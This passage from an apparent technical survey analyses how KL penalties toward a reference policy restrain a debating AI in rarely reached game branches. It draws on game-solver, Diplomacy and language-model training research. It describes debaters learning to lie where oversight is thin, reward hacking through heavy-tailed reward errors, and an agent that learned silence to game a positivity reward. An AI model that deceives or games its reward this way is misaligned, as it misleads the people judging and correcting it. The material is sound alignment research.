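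If the first player must choose Bottom with probability ξ, Right has an average advantage over Left of 0.4ξ. If we ignore the forced part of the second player's own choice, the odds of Right against Left are about exp(0.4ξ/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. With ξ and β both at 0.01, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and they stay the same if ξ and β shrink at the same rate. If β is instead ξ², or 0.0001, the exponent is 40 and the probability of Left is barely above its forced minimum. The exponent is the payoff difference times the probability of the opponent's mistake, divided by β, as in the choice rule for the own-reach penalty.

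The penalty therefore has to shrink faster than the probability of the forced moves. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that their method reaches a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if β stays below a sufficiently high power of ξ. The example suggests that the power matters because a branch reached only after two rare moves by the opponent has a reach of about ξ², so choosing β = ξ² would keep the exponent there roughly constant instead of letting it grow.

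Bernasconi and colleagues used β = ξ² in their experiments on Kuhn poker, Leduc and the card game Goofspiel. Their method's conditional regret, averaged over all information sets, was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary solvers. It was also lower than that of versions with ξ fixed at 0.01 or 0.001 and no penalty. Their method had the lowest exploitability in Kuhn poker, roughly the same exploitability as counterfactual regret minimization in Leduc, and higher exploitability than both ordinary solvers in Goofspiel.

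The average gives rare and common information sets equal weight, but a single bad reply can have little effect on it. If one information set in a thousand has a regret of 5 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.005. These results therefore don't establish that the largest error, the quantity Farina and colleagues measured, was small.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, found another benefit of combining a penalty with forced moves. They wanted a solver whose latest policy is good, because averaging neural networks is hard. It requires either training an extra network to imitate the average or storing the old networks, and large poker games need at least 100,000 iterations. They proved that their version of counterfactual regret minimization converges to the equilibrium of a game with both a penalty and forced moves.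 Without the forced moves, they could guarantee only that some policy during the run, not necessarily the last, comes close.

Their proof uses a penalty on squared probabilities, not KL divergence, and gives no convergence rate for the latest policy. The average policy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with forced moves and 1/T^(3/4) without them. As in the experiments of Bernasconi and colleagues, the penalty doesn't pull play towards a policy that anyone has judged honest.

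Both components would need changes for debate. The designer would want to force Bob's unusual challenges, so that Alice has to answer them, but would have less reason to force Alice's lies. The designer would also keep the penalty instead of letting it fade.

### Exact solutions

An iterative solver returns an approximate solution. Exact algorithms avoid this approximation error and can specify sensible replies even in branches with zero reach, but they need a complete description of the game tree.

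*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) lists the equilibrium refinements that algorithms can compute in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. For two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, these include sequential, quasi-perfect and trembling-hand perfect equilibria. Another result covers *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which only the opponent makes mistakes. This would suit a capable debater answering an unpredictable user.

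Ganzfried adds *extensive-form proper equilibrium*, which also requires worse mistakes to be much rarer than less serious ones. At each information set, if one move gives a lower payoff than another with all other choices fixed, the worse move can be at most ε times as likely as the better one. The equilibrium is a limit of such policies as ε goes to zero. Ganzfried's construction gives three moves with strictly different payoffs the relative weights 1, ε and ε², from best to worst. With ε at 0.01, the best move is 10,000 times as likely as the worst.

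The algorithm also has to recover replies in branches whose reach goes to zero in the limit. One of Ganzfried's examples has the same form as Blume and Meier's one-player game, in which the player can take 1 immediately or continue to a choice between a good move worth 1 and a bad move worth 0. When ε is 0.01, the player continues with probability 0.0099, and continues and then makes the good move with probability 0.0098. Both probabilities go to zero as ε does, so the second decision can't be determined from their separate limits. The ratio of the second probability to the first goes to one, so the player would make the good move there. Ganzfried's algorithm therefore calculates the ratios before taking the limit.

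The earlier exact methods for quasi-perfect and trembling-hand perfect equilibria run in polynomial time, but Farina and colleagues described them as only of theoretical interest. The methods need numbers with about n log n binary digits, where n is the number of a game's *sequences* (the possible series of moves by one player). For 1,000 sequences, that is about 10,000 digits per number. A later algorithm avoids such precision, but Bernasconi and colleagues note that it still doesn't scale to games of realistic size, because it solves general linear programs instead of exploiting the structure of the game tree.

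Debate trees are much larger than the trees of these poker games. Kroer and colleagues put the practical limit for linear programming at roughly 10⁸ nodes. A debate with eight statements and ten possible wordings for each has 10⁸ complete paths, and a language model can word a reply in far more than ten ways.

The exact results also assume a zero-sum game with fixed payoffs, so they don't automatically cover a debate with a KL penalty.

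## Game-playing programs: penalties applied at every decision

Forced moves cause rare branches to be reached more often. A designer could instead leave the branches rare and penalize departures from the reference equally wherever they occur. Programs for poker, Stratego and Diplomacy already use KL penalties, and some apply them at full strength in any position they reach. But most solvers keep at least part of the reach weight.

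### Why solvers keep the player's own reach

Solvers usually represent a policy in *sequence form*. The entry for each move is the product of the player's own probabilities along the path up to and including that move. If Alice cites the table in 20% of debates and would lie in 90% of her replies to a challenge, the entry for citing is 0.2 and the entry for lying is 0.18. When Bob's policy is fixed, Alice's expected payoff is linear in these entries but not in her move probabilities, because those are multiplied together along each path.

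Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2021), in *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*, describe how own-reach penalties work in this form. At each information set, the solver divides the entries by the player's own reach to recover the move probabilities, computes the local penalty, and multiplies it by own reach again. With own reach X and entries x(a), the KL version is

X × KL = Σ x(a) · ln( x(a) / (X · ρ(a)) ).

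Mathematicians call X · f(x/X) the *perspective* of f. If f is convex, its perspective is too, so a mixture of two plans never has a higher penalty than the average of their penalties.

Suppose Alice tosses a coin before the debate to choose between two plans. Under plan A she always cites the table and always lies when challenged about it. Under plan B she cites it in one debate in ten and lies at the reference rate of 1%. Overall, she cites the table in 55% of debates and lies in 91% of her replies to a challenge.

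| | Own reach | Local KL | Own reach × local KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Plan B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.55 | 3.89 | 2.14 |

The own-reach penalty for the coin toss is below the average, as convexity requires. The unweighted penalty is well above it.

Alice's objective has a single peak because the payoff is linear and the own-reach penalty is convex. If both players of a zero-sum game have such penalties, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and simple gradient methods provably approach it. An unweighted sum of penalties generally guarantees neither a unique equilibrium nor convergence to it.

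Suppose Bob always challenges the table. Alice wins half the debates in which she leaves it out, 90% of those in which she cites it and lies, and 10% of those in which she cites it and replies honestly. The reference cites the table half the time and β is 0.1. With a summed unweighted penalty, her objective has two peaks. At the honest peak, she cites the table in 2% of debates and lies in 1.2% of her replies. At the dishonest peak, she cites it in 98% and lies in 96%. The honest peak is higher, but gradual training that starts near the dishonest one will stay there. An own-reach penalty leaves one peak, which makes the result predictable but still dishonest, since she cites the table in 36% of debates and lies in 97% of her replies.

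Solvers also multiply each own-reach term by a fixed weight, chosen so that their convergence guarantees hold. For four decisions in a row, the older standard rule gives weights of 30, 14, 6 and 2 from first to last. Farina and colleagues found a rule that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, which removes from the error bound a factor that doubled with every level of the tree. Neither rule suits a debater, since each penalizes departures least at the end of the debate, where many rare branches lie.

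### Why a sampled learner uses both players' reach

Own-reach weights are awkward for a learner that only samples debates. In the trial example, Bob challenges the table in 0.5% of the debates in which Alice cites it. To estimate the own-reach penalty correctly, the learner has to multiply each local KL it observes in the challenged debates by 200. Liu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the "bidilated" penalty, avoid this correction by weighting by both players' reach. With those weights, the plain average over sampled games is the right estimate.

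Alice's penalty now depends on Bob's policy too. Because the penalty is linear in Bob's reach probabilities, it remains convex in Alice's sequence-form strategy, so the proof can still rely on there being a single equilibrium.

Sampling matters in games as large as Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Liu and colleagues put its game tree at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. A common method that tries all of one player's moves would visit more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets in each iteration, whereas a single sampled game visits at most 4,000. Their algorithm updates the policy only at the information sets in the sampled game, so it needs forced minimum probabilities to keep every information set reachable.

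At least one policy during a run of T games provably comes close to the penalised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The proof requires larger steps deeper in the tree, so that later replies can adjust before earlier choices change much. In experiments on four small games, the same step size everywhere was enough. The algorithm had lower exploitability than the other sampled methods, except in Liar's Dice, where its exploitability was 0.174 and a competitor's was 0.167. These scores don't establish that the replies in rare branches were good.

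### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues study an algorithm that can ignore reach altogether. In *magnetic mirror descent*, a player with current policy π_t chooses the next policy to maximise

Σ π(a)q(a) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t),

where q(a) is the current value of move a. The second term pulls the policy towards the fixed reference ρ, which they call the *magnet*. The third keeps it near the current policy, and a larger step size η allows a bigger change. The solution is

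π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(βη) × exp(ηq(a)) ]^(1/(1+βη)).

When Alice has two replies, each update of magnetic mirror descent divides the distance between her log-odds of lying and the soft-optimal log-odds by 1 + βη, whatever the reach probability. In the example from learning theory, a policy gradient needed 82,000 updates to reduce Alice's lying rate from 90% to 50% at a reach of 0.001. With the same β and step size, magnetic mirror descent needs 17 at any reach. With a step size of β/10, the ratio that Sokota and colleagues used in several experiments, it needs about 1,550.

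This speed depends on having accurate values at every information set for every update. The update changes only how fast Alice learns, so her lying rate still settles at 35.5%.

The convergence proof for games with several decisions covers a different version, which uses the sequence form and own-reach weights. If both players update simultaneously and η is at most β divided by the square of the largest payoff, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη with each update. With β at 0.1, payoffs of at most 1 and the largest allowed η, the distance halves about every 70 updates. Without the penalty, ordinary gradient steps can cycle or diverge.

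Liu and colleagues restate a lemma that this distance is a sum of local KLs, each weighted by the player's own reach at the equilibrium. The guarantee is therefore strong in branches that Bob makes rare and weak in branches that Alice avoids. But under own-reach weights, Alice's equilibrium reply in a branch that Bob makes rare is close to the reference, even if the reference's reply is poor.

Sokota and colleagues also applied the update separately at each information set, with ordinary action values and no reach weights. They had no proof that this would converge, but play converged to the agent quantal response equilibrium in all four games they tested: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a 2×2 version of Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's stones. These games have between 54 and 9,300 non-terminal histories.

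To approach an equilibrium of the unpenalised game, the researchers either reduced the penalty over time or let the magnet follow the current policy. Both variants performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimization or better, though its variant CFR+ performed best. For two larger games, the researchers trained neural networks by self-play and estimated exploitability by training an opponent for 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent did substantially better than the two standard learning algorithms they compared it with.

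These results suggest that per-decision penalties are practical. However, the evidence that the penalty applies at full strength in every branch comes only from the small games, where the solver could compute values throughout the tree, while the neural networks learned from sampled play.

### Penalties added during self-play

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DeepNash, a program that learned to play Stratego at the level of human experts through self-play, without search. Its method, regularized Nash dynamics, works in rounds. Each round adds a penalty to the game's rewards for deviating from a reference policy, which is random at the start. The program then trains until its policy settles, using replicator dynamics, the kind of learning rule discussed earlier for the ultimatum game. The settled policy becomes the reference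 for the next round.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, give the changed reward for a move as

original reward − β · ln(π₁/ρ₁) + β · ln(π₂/ρ₂),

where the ratios compare each player's probability for its chosen move with the reference probability. The formula contains no reach factor, but averaging over sampled games restores the full-reach weights, as in the derivation. Sampling limits magnetic mirror descent as well. The 17 updates in the rare branch would take about 17,000 debates, even if every visit gave exact values.

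The last term credits the opponent's penalty to player 1, which keeps the game zero-sum. In the three-move debate, this credit gave Bob a reason to challenge. It could also make the rare branch common in the trial example. Suppose Bob wins 40% of debates when he objects to the sample size, and 36% when he challenges the table and Alice lies at the soft-optimal rate. The credit adds 0.10 when he challenges, so he does better to challenge.

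This could be useful in debate training because it would reward Bob for finding places where Alice departs from the reference. However, Bob would get the same reward for prompting Alice to make a new honest argument, and he has to sample a challenge before he can learn that it is rewarded.

A designer would also have to drop the third step of regularized Nash dynamics, which makes each settled policy the next reference. This step helps a program reach a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but it discards the original honest reference. With it, Alice's lying rate after a challenge rises from 1% to 35.5% in the first round, 96.8% in the second and 99.9% in the third, assuming the winning chances stay the same.

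Holeček and Lisý add a learned model of the game, which generates imagined games for further training. In five-card Goofspiel, a bidding card game, each real game yields five imagined ones. Every imagined game starts from the beginning and follows the players' current policies, so it enters rare branches no more often than a real game. If a branch has a reach of 0.00001, 100,000 real games would visit it about once, and the 500,000 imagined games about five times. The imagined visits help only if the model learned enough about the branch from the one real visit.

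The imagined games sped up learning overall. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, regularized Nash dynamics needed about a quarter as many real interactions to match its previous final exploitability. In 13-card Goofspiel, the final estimate of exploitability fell from 0.356 to 0.168. But in Leduc, the default model made play worse because it failed to distinguish the private cards at the initial deal. Merging situations in this way could be a serious problem in debate, where the right reply may depend on one detail.

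### Search on arrival

A program can avoid the sampling problem by computing its policy when it reaches a position. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, piKL, whose reference policy is trained to imitate human players.

They tested piKL in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map and move at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages. At each turn, the program repeatedly simulates the players' choices and records how well each available move would have done against the others' simulated moves. If Q(a) is the average result for move a, the next simulated policy is

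π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β ln ρ(a)) / (κ + β) ),

where κ is a temperature that falls as the calculation continues. When κ is close to zero, this is the soft-optimal rule.

The calculation starts from the current position and does not depend on the probability of reaching it, so these programs apply the conditional per-decision penalty in practice. If a user asks Alice about the table for the first time, such a program would weigh the KL penalty against her chance of winning just as it would in a common branch.

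Search in chess and Go has a similar effect. Jacob and colleagues cite a result that a standard form of tree search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty at every node, with the two policies in the opposite order inside the KL. When they added search to models of human play, the models predicted human moves slightly better and played better. At the best setting, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With a much weaker penalty for departing from the human policy, accuracy fell below that of the original models. At some settings, the models with search won more than 90% of games against the original models and also predicted human moves better.

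In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and was substantially stronger against a population of earlier programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method and combined it with self-play. The resulting program, Diplodocus, draws a different β for each player in each round of the calculation, to represent people who follow human habits to different degrees. It then chooses its own move with a low β.

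Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. In a drawn game, players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. They also ranked first and third on Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

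An earlier program, DORA, learned by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly with human-like agents in the full game. Starting its training from a human imitation policy helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that the program still moved away from conventions people could work with. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes keeping the same human anchor throughout training to prevent this drift.

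Diplomacy positions vary so much that Diplodocus must often have faced ones it had never met in training, and it still played well, which is encouraging for search on arrival. But the tournament measured results over whole games, and nobody separated the rare positions from the common ones. No-press Diplomacy also has no statements that could be true or false. And Diplodocus used a low β for its own moves, so the results don't show that a program can stay close to its reference and still win.

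A debater would need reliable values for its replies in the rare branch, but the value model would have learned mostly from common branches. With β at 0.1, overestimating the benefit of lying by 0.2 would raise Alice's lying rate from 35.5% to 80%. Alice would also have to estimate how likely it is that Bob has found a real error, a kind of hidden information that no-press Diplomacy lacks because everyone sees the whole board.

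Search also has to start from a manageable set of candidate moves. Suppose Alice samples 20 replies from the reference and chooses among them in proportion to exp(Q/β). If the reference lies 1% of the time, 82% of these sets of 20 contain no lie, and her overall lying rate is about 14% instead of 35.5%. Sampling only 20 replies would also exclude most new honest arguments.

### Costs of giving every branch equal weight

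A program that searches only when it arrives at a decision ignores how likely that decision was to be reached, but it still lies at the soft-optimal rate. To keep lying in rarely reached branches near the reference rate of 1%, the designer would need to sum the penalty over all decisions without weighting it by reach, which is much harder in a large tree.

A language-model debate has too many information sets to add up the local KL at every one, so the designer has to sample some of them. If the sampling distribution is d(s), the average penalty becomes Σ d(s) × KL_s, so d(s) replaces reach as the weight on each information set. Uniform sampling would give equal weights, but if there are 100 million information sets, a sample of 1,000 will miss any particular one 99.999% of the time.

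Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games*, use a fixed sampling policy for a different purpose, to make value estimates less noisy. Each player in turn explores with this policy while the opponent plays its current one. In their "balanced" version, the explorer chooses each move in proportion to the number of actions in the part of the tree that follows it. The method approaches equilibrium with any sampling policy that gives every move a positive probability, but its speed depends on which policy is used. The method would more often visit branches that Alice avoids, but a line of argument that Bob avoids would stay rare while she explored, because he would be playing his current policy.

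An unweighted sum also depends on how the designer divides up the tree, whereas the full-reach total does not. A sum over tokens would include a penalty for every half-finished sentence Alice might have written. A line of argument Bob can phrase in ten ways would count ten times as much as one with a single phrasing.

When one network controls all the replies, the total penalty can far exceed the reward for winning. If learning a better common reply changes the policy by 0.01 nats at each of 100 million information sets, the total penalty at β = 0.1 is 100,000 times the value of a win. A designer would have to make β much smaller, which would weaken the protection in any one branch.

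The penalty can also prevent Bob from learning refutations. In a version of the three-move debate, Alice always replies honestly if challenged, so she wins only 10% of those debates. Only Bob has a penalty, with β at 0.2 and a reference that challenges 10% of false openings. Under a full-reach penalty, he would challenge 57% of false openings however rare they were, and Alice would always open honestly. Under a summed unweighted penalty, the pull towards his weak reference grows stronger relative to his payoff as false openings become rarer. In equilibrium, Alice opens falsely in 32% of debates and Bob challenges only 20% of these openings. An own-reach penalty gives the same result because Alice's choices, rather than Bob's, make his decision rare. The designer could avoid this by using different penalties for the two players, with full-reach weights for Bob.

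Finally, weighting all decisions equally preserves the reference's faults. Suppose that in a branch with a reach of 0.001, the reference lies in 20% of its replies, and lying lowers Alice's chance of winning by 0.4. With β at 0.1, a penalty weighted by full reach would let her reduce her rate of lying to 0.5%, but a summed unweighted penalty would let her reduce it only to 19.9%.

Human imitation models in chess and Go suggest that a reference can be weaker than the behaviour it copies. Jacob and colleagues report that a chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of Elo points weaker than those players, and that Go models trained on masters' games reached only mid-expert level. If honest replies are similarly hard to imitate in unfamiliar arguments, a debater held close to its reference would inherit the reference's errors where the designer is least likely to have checked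 for them.

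## Language-model experiments: what a small measured divergence leaves open

Language-model developers usually estimate the divergence from sampled responses and track a single average. That average can stay small for reasons other than low reach. For example, the reference model may also give bad replies some probability, or the sampled prompts may differ from those that users later write.

### How language-model training computes the penalty

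To estimate the full-reach penalty, the trainer usually samples responses, sums the log-ratios of each response's tokens and averages these sums over the training prompts, as in the derivation.

Applying the penalty token by token doesn't remove the reach weighting. All of Alice's local KL of 3.82 nats may come from the first token of her reply about the table, such as "Yes" or "No", but that token still appears only when Bob makes the challenge. The prompt counts as a chance move, so a kind of question that is rare in training also gets a low weight, and one that never appears is off-path.

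*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways to estimate the divergence. K1 is the log-ratio ln(π/ρ) of the sampled token. K3 is ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π), which is never negative and usually varies less. If Alice lies 90% of the time and the reference lies 1% of the time, K1 is 4.50 for a lie and −2.29 for an honest reply, K3 is 3.51 for a lie and 6.61 for an honest reply, and both average 3.82 over Alice's replies.

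Estimates with the same average can still lead to different training. A trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward, which makes every choice leading to a heavily penalised token less likely. It can also add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it token by token, with the sampled text held fixed. Shah and colleagues show that only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. The third column below shows the effect of each gradient on Alice's reply, with β at 0.1 and a gain of 0.4 from lying. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

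| Estimator and placement | Average effect at one decision | Alice's lying rate | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Penalises KL(π ‖ ρ) | 35.5% | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Rises to 100% | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Penalises KL(π ‖ ρ) but rewards KL(ρ ‖ π) | Rises to 100% | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Penalises KL(ρ ‖ π) | 75.3% | Stable |

GRPO, a popular method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, puts K3 in the loss. This penalises Alice more for giving up honest replies than for adding dishonest ones, so she lies twice as often as she would under the correct gradient. It also leaves out the effect of an early choice on later penalties, so her decision to cite the table would not reflect the penalty she may incur when Bob challenges it.

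These lying rates are the same at any positive reach, so a designer who attributes a high lying rate to rarity should first check the estimator. In the experiments, which did not measure honesty, K1 in the reward gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other.

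### When the reference is unsure

A bad reply can incur a small penalty even in a branch that every debate enters, if the reference assigns the reply a reasonably high probability. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied references that predict what trusted people would do. Such a predictor can rule out few actions in a situation its data never covered.

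Suppose no honest speaker in the reference's data was ever asked about the sums in a table, and the reference assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that an honest speaker would always claim to have checked them. Alice can then make this claim every time Bob asks, and the total KL penalty will be at most ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats, however often he asks. The total stays bounded because each claim raises the probability that the reference assigns to the next one. If the reference instead assigned each claim an independent probability of 1%, the penalty for ten claims would be 46 nats.

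The formal result concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis about the trusted people has a copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the agent's reward almost optimally. Both have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot favour the original. If the change lengthens the program by 20 bits, the copy keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and the agent can follow it with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 14 nats, however long it does so. The number of bits depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe.

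More data helps only when it includes simple events that had never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe limit on divergence hardly rises.

This result doesn't depend on low reach. In the theorem, the KL is the maximum over everything the agent might observe, so deviating in a branch that other players seldom open doesn't lower the KL. Neither an own-reach penalty nor search on arrival would fix the problem, since the local KL itself is small. The two problems may well occur together, though, because an objection that Bob seldom raises is probably also rare in the reference's training data.

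Their experiment tested part of the argument. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model. The agent earned more reward when a second model rated the student's replies as more positive. A special network design kept the agent's total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript.

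The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so the agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns and little afterwards. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated untrained Mixtral's above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

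Ten nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token, which may look negligible on a training chart. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that designers track the total KL divergence over a whole conversation.

The silence occurred in ordinary conversations, so the experiment isn't evidence about rarely reached branches. It does show that an agent can find a pattern that a reference rarely starts but readily continues. (One of the four 10-nat runs earned much less reward, and the researchers discarded it as insufficiently optimised.)

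They propose a pessimistic reference instead. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and puts the remaining probability on asking a human for help. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance of a lie at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The pessimistic reference gives the lie 0.1%, the honest reply 95%, and asking for help 4.9%. With β at 0.1, Alice lies 5.4% of the time if she has to answer. If the reference were an ordinary average of the three hypotheses, she would lie 53% of the time.

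If the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, a limit on divergence from the pessimistic reference also limits divergence from the person. This would help in rare branches, where hypotheses are most likely to disagree. But nobody knew how to compute such a reference for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues left this as an open problem.

### When the reward grows faster than the penalty

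So far, the gain from a lie in a rare branch has shrunk along with the penalty, because no lie can earn Alice more than a win. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines rewards without such a ceiling. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

They assume that the reward a model receives is its true usefulness plus an error. If the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference while being no more useful than the reference.

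The construction increases the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold t, raising it to c/t for some constant c. Rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average. Suppose that, under the reference, the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
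| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 0.00015 |

The extreme rewards contribute at least 10 in every row, but the divergence falls almost to zero. As the event becomes rarer, the reward per occurrence grows in proportion to 1/reach, while the local KL grows only with the logarithm of 1/reach. The cancellation from the derivation therefore fails, and rare deviations become the way to raise the reward with the least KL divergence.

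This can't happen in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, because Alice's reward is a share of votes between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it. The result would become relevant if a designer let the judge award an unlimited margin of victory. Even then, the theorem only establishes that such policies exist. Many other policies also score highly, and which one training produces depends on the learning process.

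They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, though some tests on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence of how heavy-tailed the errors are.

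### When the prompts change

Later work found a simpler gap that requires neither an unbounded reward nor an ideal predictor. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, assist with fewer harmful requests. One of their methods was GRPO with a K3 penalty towards the starting model (β = 0.04). They put an instruction to refuse harmful requests before every training prompt but left it out in testing, because people who run an open model may not include it.

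The logged divergence, an average per token, stayed below about 0.0019. Responses were around 770 tokens long, so the total could be nearly 1.5 nats per response. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of unsafe responses could then change by at most about 85 percentage points. If 0.0019 were the total for a whole response, the limit would be about three points.

Even a tight bound would have covered only prompts that include the instruction. Latif and colleagues explain that a bound for ordinary chat requires measuring the divergence there. In game-tree terms, training never reached the branch without the instruction, so its reach was zero and no penalty applied to it.

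The gap didn't lead to more harmful answers in this case. Without the instruction, 15.4% of responses were unsafe before GRPO training and 15.2% afterwards. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, mostly because more responses ended without a final answer, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.052). The experiment clearly shows a case where the bound doesn't apply, but it is weak evidence about how much behaviour changes in such cases.

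Sampling settings can also create branches with zero reach. Latif and colleagues sampled GRPO responses using only the most likely tokens that together covered 95% of the probability, but computed the penalty from the full distribution. If Bob's choice of objection depended on a single token and training used the same setting, his challenge to the table, which has a probability of 0.005, would never occur during training. It could reappear when someone ran the model without the cut-off.

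Another of their methods adds a term to *evolution strategies*, which try random changes to a model's weights and move towards the changes that earn more reward. The term pulls every weight back towards its starting value, so it restrains the model without measuring its responses. The share of unsafe responses was 9.9% with the term and 13.8% without it. The difference was 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.1.

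This anchor resists all changes to the weights equally, whereas a KL penalty resists only those that affect responses to the sampled prompts. The anchor could therefore limit how much a debater's behavior changes even in branches that training never visits. But a small change in the weights can produce a large change in the probability of a lie, and nobody measured how the two were related. Each method had only one training run.

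### Worst-case and chi-squared penalties

A designer could instead limit the largest local KL in the tree. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) gives a theorem in which the guaranteed improvement from one policy update falls in proportion to the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any state.

A hard limit on the maximum local KL from the fixed reference would protect rare branches well. If every local KL had to stay below 0.01 nats, Alice could lie in at most 2.7% of her replies to the challenge, no matter how rarely Bob made it. The same limit on the average KL would let her lie every time, because doing so adds only 0.0046 nats.

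In practice, trainers limit the average KL divergence rather than the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes trust-region methods that limit the average over the states the current policy visits, and proves that this limit also bounds how much one update can reduce the expected payoff. The bound applies to the expected payoff over the whole game, so a policy can satisfy it and still reply badly in a rare branch. In language-model training, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise replaces the maximum over prompts with a batch average to keep the calculation tractable.

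These limits also apply between one policy and the next, so if each update may move a reply by 0.01 nats, Alice's lying rate can rise from 1% to 90% in fewer than 20 updates. The budgeted network of Cohen and colleagues comes closer to what a debate designer wants, because it enforces a limit relative to the fixed reference on every transcript the agent encounters. But their budgets of 10 and 20 nats were too loose to prevent a single lie, which requires only 4.6 nats.

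*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces the KL penalty on action probabilities with a chi-squared penalty on *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (μ_π − μ_ρ)²/μ_ρ, where μ_π and μ_ρ are the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies. In several test environments where agents could exploit a flawed reward, occupancy penalties led to better results on the true reward than penalties on action probabilities. The chi-squared occupancy penalty was also less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version.

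If Alice cites the table as often as the reference does, the rare branch contributes its reach times a local chi-squared divergence. For constant lying the local value is 99, compared with 4.6 for KL. If the designer subtracts a multiple of the total, reach cancels just as it did before. With a coefficient of 0.1, Alice lies 3.0% of the time at any positive reach instead of 35.5%, because chi-squared rises much faster as she leaves the reference. (The two coefficients have different units, so this isn't a fair contest at equal strength.)

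Chi-squared also removes the advantage in the heavy-tailed example, where its value is about 100 in all three rows. If the tails were heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the same construction would drive even chi-squared to zero.

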